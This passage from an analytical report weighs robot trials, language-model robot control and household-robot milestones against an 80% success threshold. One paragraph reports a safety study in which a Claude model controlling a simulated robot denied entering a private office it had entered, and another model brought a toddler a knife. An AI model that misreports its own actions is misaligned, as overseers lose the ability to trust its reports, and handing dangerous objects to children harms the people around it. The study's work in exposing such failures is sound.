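If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the overall success rate would be about 52% to 61%. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts in the same home, it would be about 49% to 64%. Either way, bad luck can't explain the gap to 80%. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded at least once in every home. But with an average of 56%, at most about 70% of the homes could have reached an 80% success rate, so the result also falls short of the two-part form.

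The robot was much better with single objects than these rates suggest. If every toy had the same independent chance of ending up in the basket, a 40% success rate with about 14 toys would mean the robot succeeded with each toy about 94% of the time. The same calculation gives about 89% for each towel. To tidy the whole room 80% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with each toy about 98% of the time, making a quarter as many mistakes. To reach 80% on the towel task, it would need to make half as many.

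Some of the successes might fail a stricter test. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a video in which the robot spends more than five minutes on four towels. An adult would probably need a minute or two, so the robot was near or over the limit of three times an adult's time. In another video, the robot tidied a room in only about a minute and a half. It missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again without help, which is the kind of recovery a household robot needs. However, a person handed it the basket, which a strict tester would count as an intervention.

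### What was new to the robot

Figure's "zero-shot" claim applies to both the homes and the objects. The company bought the toys, towels and bedding separately, and the robot used whatever beds, sofas and folding surfaces each home had. Staff scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels at any angle and rumpled the bedding, so no two attempts started from the same arrangement.

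The chores were familiar because Figure had fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each one, on data recorded elsewhere. It used the same three versions in all 30 homes. Index probably also contained people doing similar chores, since 爱范儿 reports that none of the test tasks made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data.

Each chore had its own version, so the staff in effect told the robot what to do by choosing which version to run. The trial gives almost no evidence of how well the robot follows spoken or written instructions, because nobody asked it to do things like leave the blue towel out or put the toys somewhere else.

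It is also unclear how much these homes resembled occupied ones. 极客公园's reporter wrote that they still looked rather like 30 well-lit show homes. A rented house probably has less clutter than a family's, and fewer people walking through it.

Three chores are a small part of what an owner might ask for. The invented household described earlier makes 80 requests a week, of which 24 are for tidying, bed-making or laundry. A robot with Figure's success rates that could do only these chores would complete about 12 of the 80 requests, or 15%, even if its rates for toys and towels applied to all tidying and laundry. Figure's robots can do other things, such as loading a dishwasher, but the company demonstrated those in places where it had collected training data.

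### The dispute over whether Helix 2.5 generalises

腾讯科技 reports that the two versions in the table had the same architecture, task data and scoring, and differed only in pretraining. The gap between 8% and 56% is far too large to be chance, so pretraining on human behaviour helped the robot in new homes.

The version without pretraining was a weak baseline, though, because it started from random values. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from an existing vision-language model that could already recognize objects such as towels and toys. A comparison with a model like that would show more clearly what Index adds.

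According to 爱范儿, Figure's Helix 2.5 used half as much task data as Helix 02 and roughly matched, in 30 unfamiliar homes, the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site where Figure had collected data. If that is right, many of the failures in the new homes had little to do with unfamiliarity. Picking up 14 toys in a row without a mistake, for example, is hard in any home. The two models differ in other ways, so the match is only suggestive. Testing Helix 2.5 in homes where it had practised would show how much unfamiliarity lowers its success rate.

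极客公园 reports that two competitors criticised the trial soon after Figure published it. Tony Zhao, who runs the household robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. In Sunday's own test, its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Each attempt involved one garment, whereas Figure's robot had to fold four towels and put them all in a basket. At Sunday's rate, a robot would fold four garments in a row about 96% of the time, so the longer task doesn't explain the whole gap. The robot's familiarity with the place and the garments matters at least as much as the length of the task.

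Nikolai Ensslen, who co-founded the robot motion-control company Synapticon and now develops humanoid systems, made a more radical criticism. He welcomed Figure's openness about its success rate but said the numbers prove that imitation learning, in which a robot learns by copying recorded behaviour, doesn't generalise. In his view, a system generalises only if it works every time it is put in a new place.

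That standard seems to confuse generalisation with reliability. A robot that fails 44% of the time both in its own laboratory and in a stranger's living room generalises well but is unreliable. To show that Helix 2.5 generalises poorly, Ensslen would need evidence that it does much better in familiar homes, and the comparison with Helix 02 is weak evidence that it does not. Zhao's objection is harder to dismiss, because Wang's definition also requires a robot to be reliable enough to complete 80% of tasks.

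When Zhao asked earlier why the Helix 02 videos showed the robot handling only plastic tableware, Adcock posted a video of it handling glass. More broadly, Figure is trying to solve the reliability problem with more data. The company trained models on Index datasets of four sizes, each twice as large as the last, and found that the error in predicting the robot's next movement fell with every doubling. A curve fitted to the first three results predicted the fourth almost exactly. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power and says that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, or roughly 50,000 hours a day.

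But the curve measures prediction error, not finished chores, which are what an owner cares about. Figure's comparison has only two data points for finished chores, 8% without Index and 56% with it. That is too few to tell whether another doubling would add ten percentage points or two.

### Language models at the controls

Helix 2.5 had to learn its three chores from recordings of them. GPT-6 Astra can attempt a task nobody has trained it for, and Wang cited it as a reason for moving his forecast forward in October.

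People had tried using language models to control robots before. *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, a September 2026 evaluation of Astra, cites an early example in which GPT-4 planned the path of a robot's hand but needed separate models to locate objects. In July 2026, Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several language models control of simulated robots, including a humanoid, and of a real Unitree robot dog (*Claude plays robotics*).

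Interest in using Astra for robotics grew quickly after OpenAI released the model on 3 September. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces this interest to OpenAI's demonstrations of Astra designing three-dimensional objects such as a car transmission, which made people wonder whether it could also move a robot. The following week, OpenAI employee Thijs Simonian connected Astra to a cheap robot arm, gave it paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams calls the fifth version of the painting astonishingly good.

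In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra used this kind of control on real robot arms. It received the instruction, live images from a head camera and two wrist cameras, and the arms' measured state. It first wrote its own control program, which sent the arms a new target position 30 times a second and stopped them if something was unsafe. It then studied the scene, chose a movement lasting one to three seconds, let the program carry it out and looked again. The researchers concluded that Astra was already a capable planner but that models built for robots were still better at physical execution.

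In simulation, Astra outperformed nine of those models on RoboLab, a benchmark of varied object-handling tasks, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time, and 69.2% with ten times the budget. The best of the others, FLUX 3 Action, reached 42.9%. It is a world action model, which combines a world model's predictions with robot control. The best VLA, π0.5, reached 28.0%. Although the other models' scores come from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than side-by-side tests with Astra, its 14-point lead over FLUX 3 Action is substantial.

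Galbot tested Astra on a wider range of problems in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra did best at navigation, following route instructions successfully in 92% of attempts and finding a requested object in 82%, although the searches involved long detours. With a robot hand, it struggled to coordinate the fingers around an object.

Galbot's team improved Astra's results by pairing it with a robot model, π0.5. Astra could correct the choice of target and prepare the contact, and π0.5 then took over the movement. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a subset of the RoboDojo benchmark. On another benchmark, RoboCasa365, it succeeded in 38.7% of attempts when the robot also had to move around.

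This division of labour makes sense because the LIBERO-Plus tests showed that many VLAs largely ignore the wording of an instruction, and language models are best at interpreting instructions. Astra, however, lacks the movements that a VLA has learned from thousands of recordings.

The same pattern appears in RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark (not to be confused with RoboColosseum, the test at 124 real sites). 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on four language models that controlled robots there through the same software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra nearly tied overall, at 76.28% and 75.99%. The language models were far better than specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than Paimon, a specialised model, at more complicated handling such as opening doors and pouring.

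In one failure in that test, the language model recognised a cooking pot, but the robot gripped it too awkwardly to lift it properly. When the testers added a hint to grip the handles, the robot lifted the pot steadily with both hands. A person in an unfamiliar kitchen rarely needs such a hint, and giving one would count as an intervention under the rules for a complete task.

RoboColiseum also tested Astra with parts of the control software removed. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, Astra's success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. Without a record of its earlier actions, it completed two of four block-placing tasks, down from all four, because it kept repeating the same failed movement after picking up the block. This fits Wang's diagnosis quite well, since a model that can't measure the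 gap between its intended and actual movements needs far more attempts to close it.

These results mostly concern one family of models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* warns against generalizing its positive findings to all leading language models. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) notes that most of the early studies focus on particular benchmarks and so give only a partial picture of what Astra can do.

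### A simulated Unitree humanoid

The language-model test most closely connected to Wang's products uses a simulated Unitree G1. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published it on 25 November 2026, a month after a preview in which language models controlled a physical robot arm in its laboratory.

The simulated G1 has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. After the practice rounds, each model made ten scored attempts at each of the ten tasks. Artificial Analysis changed the details of the tasks as well as the rooms, so a model that had practised one melody on the toy piano had to play another.

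The November version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. With partial credit, the scores rise to 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Judged by those scores, Astra would be nine points below Wang's threshold.

Astra's 61% average includes tasks it has mastered and tasks it can't do at all. It succeeded every time at the toy piano, at adding a number on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. Every model also walked the robot to its goal every time without disturbing a package. Those four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, leaving 21 in 60 attempts at the other six.

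The six tasks include most of the housework. The dishwasher task was to move one dish from a table to the rack, and only five dishes ended up there in 90 attempts across all the models. The laundry task was to move everything from a chair into a washing machine, and no model got any of the items in.

The other household tasks were carrying a box to a shelf, pouring water through a coffee dripper and watering plants. The robot could spill up to 20% of the water in the plant task and still pass, though a resident would probably not call that much spillage a success.

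These strengths are almost the reverse of those in Figure's trial. Helix 2.5 folded four unfamiliar towels in most of its attempts but had a separate version for each of its three chores. One language model could play a melody, do sums and find checkmate, but couldn't put a sock in a drum. The comparison is rough because a simulated G1 with three fingers per hand is a different machine from Figure's, and simulators reproduce cloth poorly. But a robot that meets Wang's definition would need both the dexterity to handle unfamiliar objects and the range to do many different tasks.

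Neither this test nor RoboColosseum shows how well a real Unitree humanoid would do in an unfamiliar home. The models in RoboColosseum controlled real G1s, but only after they were trained on site.

### Speed, cost and safety

Galbot's tests show how far language models are from controlling a walking robot in real time. Thirty seconds of simulated walking took 250 calls to Astra, which averaged 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The researchers paused the simulation during each call, which can't be done with a real humanoid halfway through a step.

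A slow language model can still direct a robot, because a conventional controller can keep the robot upright while the model decides where to go. The robot can pause for longer when putting a plate in a rack than when walking, but its owner still has to wait.

The best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on the RoboDojo benchmark's physical robots, according to Playground. A single attempt takes roughly 3 minutes and costs $12 in model use, but because most attempts fail, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115. A model that rarely failed would need about a tenth of the time and money per completed task, even if nothing else improved.

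Playground expects this to happen soon. Its index rates robot models by how often they outscore one another. Since September, the leader's odds of beating an old reference model have doubled about every five weeks, compared with every five months over the previous two years. If the faster pace lasted another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of those hardest tasks, rather than the roughly one in four it would complete at the slower pace.

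Progress has clearly sped up, including on precision tasks, where the index had not measurably risen in the year to August 2026. But the faster trend covers less than three months. Two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, added 281 points to the top rating within eight days, which on Playground's scale multiplies the odds by about five. A projection that depends so much on two releases could easily be wrong in either direction. Playground also sells evaluations to robot developers, so it benefits commercially from a fast-moving field.

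Playground's data partly support Wang's belief that robots will improve along with general AI. Among 21 language models, those that write better code usually control robots better (rank correlation 0.81). But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than expected from its coding scores. Playground suggests that AI companies have started training their models specifically for robots, although its public data can't confirm this. If so, the recent jump came partly from robot-specific work and would not automatically continue as models improve in other areas.

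Success rates don't measure what a robot does when it misunderstands a room. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

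Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed these situations to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict what would happen in an ordinary home. The rates do suggest that a tester should check what a robot has done instead of relying on its report. They also suggest that a robot that completes 80% of its tasks could fail at the rest in ways much worse than leaving a towel unfolded.

### The results set against the definition

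No result in the table below combines a humanoid, a real unfamiliar home, a wide range of chores and unrestricted instructions. The highest rate comes from one of the narrowest tests, in which π0.5 only had to put a named object in a drawer or a sink. Black and colleagues also tested that model on longer chores in three real homes, but gave partial credit. RoboColosseum, where independent operators chose tasks on the spot at real sites, has the lowest rates. Its figures understate what the best robots can do because it included weak models, but the company tests probably overstate how well a robot would handle whatever a resident asked.

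| Test | Real or simulated | New homes | Range of tasks | Free instructions | Success rule | Rate | Scored or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's definition | Real | Yes | Everyday or "main" tasks | Yes | Unspecified | 80% | Unspecified |
| Helix 2.5 | Real humanoid | Yes, 30 | Three trained chores | No, one model version per chore | Whole chore, time limit, no safety interventions | 56% | Figure |
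| π0.5, named objects | Real wheeled robot | Yes, kitchens | One kind of task | Only the object's name varied | Named object put away | 83% for known kinds of object, 94% for new kinds | Physical Intelligence |
| RoboColosseum | Real | Yes, among 124 sites | Wide, chosen on site | Operators chose the tasks | Task completed | 30.7% on easy tasks, 0.4% on the hardest | Independent operators |
| RoboDojo, hardest tasks | Real | No | Fixed benchmark tasks | No | Whole task | About 10% | Playground |
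| Simulated G1 with GPT-6.2 Astra | Simulated humanoid | New simulated rooms | Ten practised tasks | No, set goals with varying details | Whole task | 61% | Artificial Analysis |
| RoboLab with GPT-6 Astra | Simulated | No | Varied object handling | No, default wording | Task success | 57.1%, or 69.2% with ten times the budget | *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* |

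## Other milestones set for general-purpose robots

Many people besides Wang have proposed milestones for the arrival of general-purpose robots. Some picked a single chore that looked too hard for a machine. Others look at how many tasks a robot can do, how long it works without help, or how many robots a company sells. Several of these milestones are so vague that no robot could be shown to fail them, but most cover something that Wang's 80% leaves out.

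### The coffee test and other hard feats

The best-known milestone comes from a prediction that robots would never reach it. In 2007 Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told a Brazilian technology magazine that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007) quotes the interview at length. Wozniak said that making coffee depends on skills people take 10 or 20 years to learn, such as finding their way through a house and recognising what might be a coffee machine. He thought nobody could program this, and that a robot would have to watch how people make coffee. Charcoal Design objected that programmers could do the learning themselves and write down the result, as they had for chess computers. Wozniak's "never" looks much too strong, but he was right about the method, since robot makers now train their models on video of people doing chores.

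A few years later, someone at a workshop on artificial general intelligence turned the prediction into a test, described in Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The robot starts at the front door of a house whose occupant has no connection with the developers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee the way the occupant likes it and serve it in another room. It can ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Supporters later added complications, such as knocking at the wrong door or using an incomplete coffee pot.

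The householder would easily notice a failure. The test is also stricter than Wang's definition because it explicitly forbids physical help and starts outside the house. But it doesn't fix how many houses the robot must succeed in. The nearest thing to a pass mark is the proposer's guess that a ten-year-old, after a week's practice in various homes, could make coffee in the vast majority of them. If the test is divided into six steps (knocking, explaining, finding the kitchen, finding the supplies, brewing, serving), a robot would need to get each one right about 96% of the time to succeed in four homes out of five.

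The proposer also argued that the test would be hard to cheat. A company that only wanted coffee could build a coffee machine into the robot, so the only economical way to pass would be to build a general learner, which could then pick up similar chores. This argument now looks weak, because Figure's robots did chores in unfamiliar homes with a separately trained version of the model for each chore. Nothing obvious stops a company from training a version only for coffee, which would produce a robot that can do nothing else.

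No robot seems to have passed the full test, which includes walking into a stranger's house and finding the coffee. The Wikipedia article *Artificial general intelligence* lists two partial attempts. In January 2024, a Figure humanoid worked a Keurig pod machine after learning from video demonstrations. In 2025, University of Edinburgh researchers published work on a robot arm that follows spoken instructions.

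Laundry is harder than making coffee. Fung, writing for The Conversation in October 2026, contrasts it with sprinting. The humanoid Tiangong Ultra had just run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. In a sprint, the location of the finish line is known, whereas a T-shirt changes shape as soon as the robot picks up a corner. Fung would want to see whether a robot recovers when a sleeve slips from its hand. Wang's definition doesn't measure recovery separately, although a robot that can't recover is unlikely to reach 80%.

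In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a broader set of chores, the "Humanoid Olympic Games". Each of the five events has bronze, silver and gold tasks, and the fifteen tasks include opening a self-closing door, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. They require robots to apply force, use their fingertips and work with wet hands, which a tester could easily leave out of a list of "everyday tasks". In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that it had trained its model on tasks from the list and that its robots had managed several, including turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan. A published list can therefore become a training target within months. Completing a task after training on it is still an achievement, but it is weak evidence that a robot could do a task outside the list.

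### Breadth of ability

Galbot's founder, Wang He, has set the milestone closest to Wang Xingxing's. He expects the industry to reach its ChatGPT moment by the end of 2028, based on how fast data are accumulating and on trends in the models. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), from July, he says that models trained on massive datasets could by themselves achieve a success rate of 70% to 80% on tasks they were never specifically trained for.

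The two founders use nearly the same number for different things. Wang Xingxing requires the place to be new but hasn't settled whether the robot may have practised the chore. For Wang He, the task must be new, though the robot could presumably do it in a familiar room. A company that trains a robot on the twenty most common chores in a thousand homes might satisfy the first definition and make no progress toward the second.

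By August the difference had narrowed, at least in the press. The Next Web reported Wang He's milestone as 70% to 80% of *everyday* tasks without special training, and asked whether the similar numbers reflected real engineering consensus or "a phrase that has hardened into an industry talking point". The second seems more likely, because neither founder has published a calculation that gives 80% rather than 70% or 90%.

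Wang He's threshold also can't be tested without a list of tasks. The success rates that Physical Intelligence reports for π0.7 on new tasks already overlap with the range Wang He expects in 2028, but few people would conclude that the ChatGPT moment arrived in April 2026. The company chose those tasks, and a less favorable selection would probably give much lower rates.

Galbot's demonstrations include people interfering with the task, a difficulty that Wang Xingxing never mentions. At a Shanghai AI conference in July, one of its robots made breakfast while spectators moved the bread, shifted the kettle and put their hands over the cups. According to China Daily, the robot found its targets again and finished every step. The demonstration took place at a trade-fair stand rather than in an unfamiliar home, but people getting in the way are a large part of what makes a home difficult for robots.

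Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) gives the broadest count of what robots can do, though it covers paid work rather than chores. It estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical job tasks in the United States. Its index counts a task if any robot can do it, mostly in a limited setting, so specialised machines count towards the total. Driving and warehouse work score high, but present robots can do little of a nurse's or a general repairer's work, even in highly controlled surroundings. Wang's 80% is a stricter standard because it requires one robot to do most things in a place nobody has prepared for it.

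### Working without help, and doing it again

Adcock's standard for Figure is that a humanoid should be able to "enter a home it has never seen and immediately get to work", using its whole body and acting on its own. This rules out mapping the house first or relying on a remote operator. The short versions of Wang's definition don't rule out either. Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence expressed a similar priority in April 2025, calling generalisation, even on simple tasks, a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

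But Adcock gave no pass mark. Figure's robots succeeded in 56% of their attempts in the 30 homes, which could count as a pass or a fail under his wording. Wang's definition is clearly better here, because 56% is below its 80% threshold.

Fung suggests measuring a robot's independence by how long it works before a person has to step in. Carmakers already use a similar measure. Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, told iNews24 and other reporters in Seoul in November 2026 that Tesla's driving software can now go three to five hours without the driver intervening.

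This would be a useful addition to Wang's percentage for household robots. If two robots each complete 80% of their tasks and need help with the rest, one that attempts a task every hour will need help every five hours on average, while one that attempts ten an hour will need it every half hour. The second robot gets ten times as much done, but its owner has to stay home to help it.

Talla was more interested in repetition than in a single success. To spread to millions or tens of millions of units, he said, robots must be accurate across many tasks, reliable when they repeat them, safe, affordable, and not off-putting to the people around them. He set no thresholds for these five conditions, so nobody could show that a robot had failed them. Wang's definition covers only the first condition and part of the second.

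Some proposals use a graded scale instead of a single threshold. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis proposed five levels: scripted motion (level 0), picking up varied objects (level 1), moving around independently (level 2), low-skill handling (level 3) and tasks that depend on controlling force (level 4). A Chinese industry standard from the same year grades humanoids from L1 to L5 on perception, decision-making, execution and interaction.

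Scales like these record progress that a pass-or-fail threshold misses. A robot that improves from 30% to 70% of tasks would fail Wang's 80% test both times. Separate grades also suit current robots, since a humanoid controlled by GPT-6 Astra might score well on interaction and badly on execution. Neither scale replaces a test in real homes, though. The SemiAnalysis levels also rank kinds of work rather than how much supervision a robot needs, so a level-3 robot could still need a person watching it all day.

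### Huang's announcements

Jensen Huang has come closest to announcing that the moment has already happened. At the CES electronics show in January 2025, he said the "ChatGPT moment for robotics" was "around the corner" (Fortune, 2025). At the next CES, on 5 January 2026, he said in Nvidia's press release that the moment "is here" (Nvidia, 2026), but in his keynote that it was "nearly here" (Fortune, 2026).

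Huang's only explanation of the term is a statement quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), which says the moment comes when machines "begin to understand, reason and act in the real world". He named robotaxis among the first to benefit. Nobody could use this standard to show that the moment had not come, because some machine has always just begun to do these things. The standard is also not specific to humanoids or homes.

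Nvidia is more cautious in the press release's small print, where it lists "the ChatGPT moment for robotics being here" among its forward-looking statements, which actual results may contradict. This is standard legal language, but forward-looking statements are about the future, and Nvidia says the moment has already arrived.

Ten months later, Talla gave a more useful account than his boss had. According to iNews24, self-driving cars and the mobile robots that carry goods around factories and warehouses have entered early commercial use, and about ten times as many of those mobile robots went into service in the past year as in the year before. General-purpose humanoids have not reached that stage. Talla said the robot "brain" was not yet good enough for very precise work with five fingers and would need considerable further research. Any ChatGPT moment for robotics in January evidently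 did not include the kind of robot Wang is talking about.

### Counting sales

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Elon Musk. One of its milestones is delivering a million robots. Deliveries are easy to count, but they also reflect price and demand, which are not part of Wang's definition.

Sales are weak evidence of generality, because a company can sell a robot that isn't general at all. According to The Next Web, Chinese makers delivered over 40,000 humanoids between January and June 2026, nearly all of those sold worldwide, and most of the customers were still universities and research institutes. Sales to households are a little more informative, but the buyer may still be getting human labour. When the robot maker 1X began taking orders for its household humanoid NEO in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators help with chores the robot had not learned.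 A company could therefore meet a sales target by selling a million robots that each need an operator, even if none of them met Wang's 80 percent threshold.

| Milestone | Date | What it mainly measures | Could anyone recognise a failure? | What it adds to Wang's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | 2007, rules added later | One hard feat | Yes, in any one house | Getting in, no physical help |
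| The whole laundry | October 2026 | One long chore | Yes | Recovery from slips |
| Humanoid Olympic Games | 2025 | Fifteen hard feats | Yes | Force, fingertips, wet hands |
| Wang He's 70–80% | July 2026 | Breadth | Only with an agreed list of tasks | The task must be new |
| Adcock's standard | September 2026 | New homes and independence | No, it has no pass mark | No set-up time |
| Talla's five conditions | November 2026 | Reliability and readiness for sale | No, they have no thresholds | Safety, cost, acceptance |
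| Huang's "is here" | January 2026 | Nothing definite | No | Nothing |
| A million Tesla robots | November 2025 | Sales | Yes | Price and demand |

Most milestones that a robot can clearly fail are narrow, while the broad ones tend to be vague. Wang's definition is unusual because it is broad but includes a numerical threshold, which is probably why people quote it so often.

### Present forecasts and the record of past ones

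In November 2025, traders in a small play-money market on the forecasting site Manifold put the chance of a robot passing the coffee test before 2029 at 56%. In similar markets, the odds were 80% for a pass before 2030 (as of April 2025) and 92% for one before 2035 (as of January 2025). All three prices predate Figure's trial and GPT-6 Astra, so traders would quite possibly give higher odds now.

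Even so, the 56% is useful for checking Wang Xingxing's forecast. A robot that completes 80% of everyday tasks in unfamiliar homes could very likely make coffee in at least one of them, but a robot that can make coffee may be unable to do much else. Anyone who accepts the 56% should therefore give Wang Xingxing's definition a lower chance of being met by the end of 2028. His latest forecast and Wang He's both fall within that period.

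The history of automation suggests a much slower forecast. Anthropic finds that over the past 50 years, robots have each year become able to do about 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't. They still can't do a quarter of physical job tasks, so at that pace they would reach 80% in about eleven years. That 80% includes work done by specialised machines in limited settings, which makes it an easier target than Wang's. However, most of those 50 years came before robots could learn from large datasets, so the average may be a poor guide to the next five. The recent doubling times in Playground's index suggest a far faster pace, but they are based on only a few months of data. The true pace is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two.

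Forecasts of household robots have a poor record going back decades. A plot by Bhamidipaty and colleagues, titled "Robotics is always about a decade away", compares the arrival dates that forecasters gave for household or general-purpose robots with the years in which they gave them. The plot separates researchers, industry and government, and press and analysts, with fainter dots for predictions that aren't due yet. One Wall Street analyst said in TIME in 1983 that personal robots were still ten years away from a real market. In 2005 South Korea's information minister predicted that every Korean household would have a robot by 2020.

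Wozniak's two opposing predictions were both wrong, or nearly so. Eight years after saying "never", he told a trade-show audience in Chicago that he expected humanoids to become common in homes and factories in the near future (Weber, 2015, *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*). He also challenged an inventor, ideally aged about 15, to build a robot that could walk into his house and brew a perfect cup of coffee. More than eleven years later, humanoids are still rare in homes.

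This record has two limitations. Newspapers are more likely to print a bold prediction than a dull one, so a collection of published forecasts probably makes forecasters look more optimistic than they were. A long run of false alarms also shows that the forecasters were bad at predicting dates, but it doesn't show that what they forecast is still far away. Bhamidipaty and colleagues themselves think general-purpose robots are coming, and point to models that work in unfamiliar settings and transfer skills between robot bodies.

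The record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, including Wang's. His slow case in August 2026 was five to ten years, in line with the traditional forecast of a decade. His latest forecast of one or two years is much bolder than the pattern in the plot's title, and it has the merit that it can be checked fairly soon.

### The sceptics' case

Rodney Brooks, co-founder of Roomba maker iRobot, made the best-known argument against the humanoid companies' plans in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025. He disputed the idea that robots can learn to use their hands from video of people using theirs. Human hands contain thousands of touch sensors, and people with numbed fingertips struggle to light a match, but video doesn't record what fingers feel. Brooks also argued that machine learning succeeded with speech and images because engineers had already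 worked out how to capture the right data and prepare them for learning. Nobody has done this for touch, so in his view collecting more video won't supply the data robots need.

Wang makes a similar complaint about poor touch feedback, but he expects the industry to solve the problem within a few years.

One reply is that many chores don't need much touch. People who steer robots by remote control usually get no sense of touch from the grippers, yet they still fold shirts and clear tables, so cameras must be enough for much housework. The robots that turned the key and washed the pan for Physical Intelligence had simple grippers rather than human-like hands. Pretraining on data about human behaviour also helped Figure's robots a lot.

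These results weaken the conclusion that people often draw from Brooks's essay, that humanoids can't become useful at home until someone solves the problem of touch. They don't refute the essay itself, which is about human-like dexterity, because toys, towels and duvets don't need precise handling. Wang's 80% would require little dexterity if the tasks were mostly fetching and tidying, but a lot if they included cooking, sewing on buttons and opening jars. Talla, whose company sells to humanoid makers and so has a reason to be optimistic, agrees with Brooks that fine work with five fingers is still some way off, although he attributes this to the robot's intelligence rather than its sense of touch.

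Some of Fung's doubts have held up better than others. One is that skills can't be moved from one robot to another like an app, because a humanoid has to shift its hips and feet to reach across a table and a fixed arm doesn't. The Open X-Embodiment project has pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot to get around this problem. π0.7 folded shirts with unfamiliar arms, which shows that at least some skills transfer, though those arms didn't have to balance.

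Fung also wrote that even folding remains a challenge. This is hard to reconcile with Sunday Robotics' near-perfect results, at least for a robot working in a familiar place. Fung's broader claim that no robot reliably does laundry from start to finish still holds.

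## Whether 80 percent would be enough for wide use

Wang calls his threshold the industry's real tipping point, which implies that many people will start to want a robot once it completes about 80% of tasks in unfamiliar places. This is plausible for errands that a robot runs while its owner is at home, but less convincing for a robot that works alone in the house, because the owner needs to know what happens in the other 20% of cases.

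### How far the comparison with ChatGPT goes

ChatGPT spread fast even though it was often wrong. OpenAI released it in November 2022 with a warning that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. Within a week, the programming forum Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with it because too few were correct. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT still reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

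Users put up with the chatbot's errors partly because they learned which requests worked. Someone who found it bad at arithmetic could still use it to write emails. Robot owners could adapt in the same way, but only if the failures are predictable. If a robot always fails at the same two chores out of ten, its owner will soon stop asking for those and see almost no failures. But an owner can't learn to avoid failures that happen one time in five on every chore. Current robots show both patterns. GPT-6.2 Astra mastered some of its tasks on the simulated G1 and rarely completed others, whereas Figure's robots were unreliable at all three of their chores.

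A general robot would also bring in data and money. Ten thousand household robots with ten requests a day each would make 100,000 attempts a day, almost 240 times as many as Figure's whole trial in 30 homes. At 80% success, about 20,000 of those would fail, and engineers could study the failures if owners let the company record them. But both data and money could come well before robots reach 80%. Investors were already valuing Unitree at as much as $66 billion the day before Wang said the breakthrough could take ten years.

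The comparison is weaker in another respect, because robots are harder to try. ChatGPT was free and ran in a browser, and a user could ignore a bad answer or ask again within seconds. Quiroz-Gutierrez doubts that robots can easily follow the same path, because they are so complex. Manufacturing is a more concrete obstacle. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the market research firm IDC forecasts shipments of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030. At 750,000 a year, shipping 100 million robots would take about 133 years. A breakthrough would raise the forecast, but manufacturers would still have to build a robot for each new owner.

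### What the failures would cost

Suppose a household makes ten requests a day. At an 80% success rate, the robot fails at two of them on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance of a day without a failure is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Real failures in one home tend to cluster. This usually means more days without a failure and more days with several, though the average is still two a day.

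Whether two failures a day are acceptable depends on how much time each one wastes. Let *b* be the time the owner saves when the robot succeeds, *c* the time lost when it fails, and *p* the success rate. The robot saves time on average if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, so *c*/*b* must be below *p*/(1 − *p*). At 80%, this means a failure must waste less than four times as much time as a success saves.

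| Success rate | Failures a week | Days without a failure | Chance that five tasks in a row all succeed | Most a failure may cost, as a multiple of what a success saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 11% | 33% | 4 |
| 90% | 7 | 35% | 59% | 9 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 60% | 77% | 19 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 90% | 95% | 99 |

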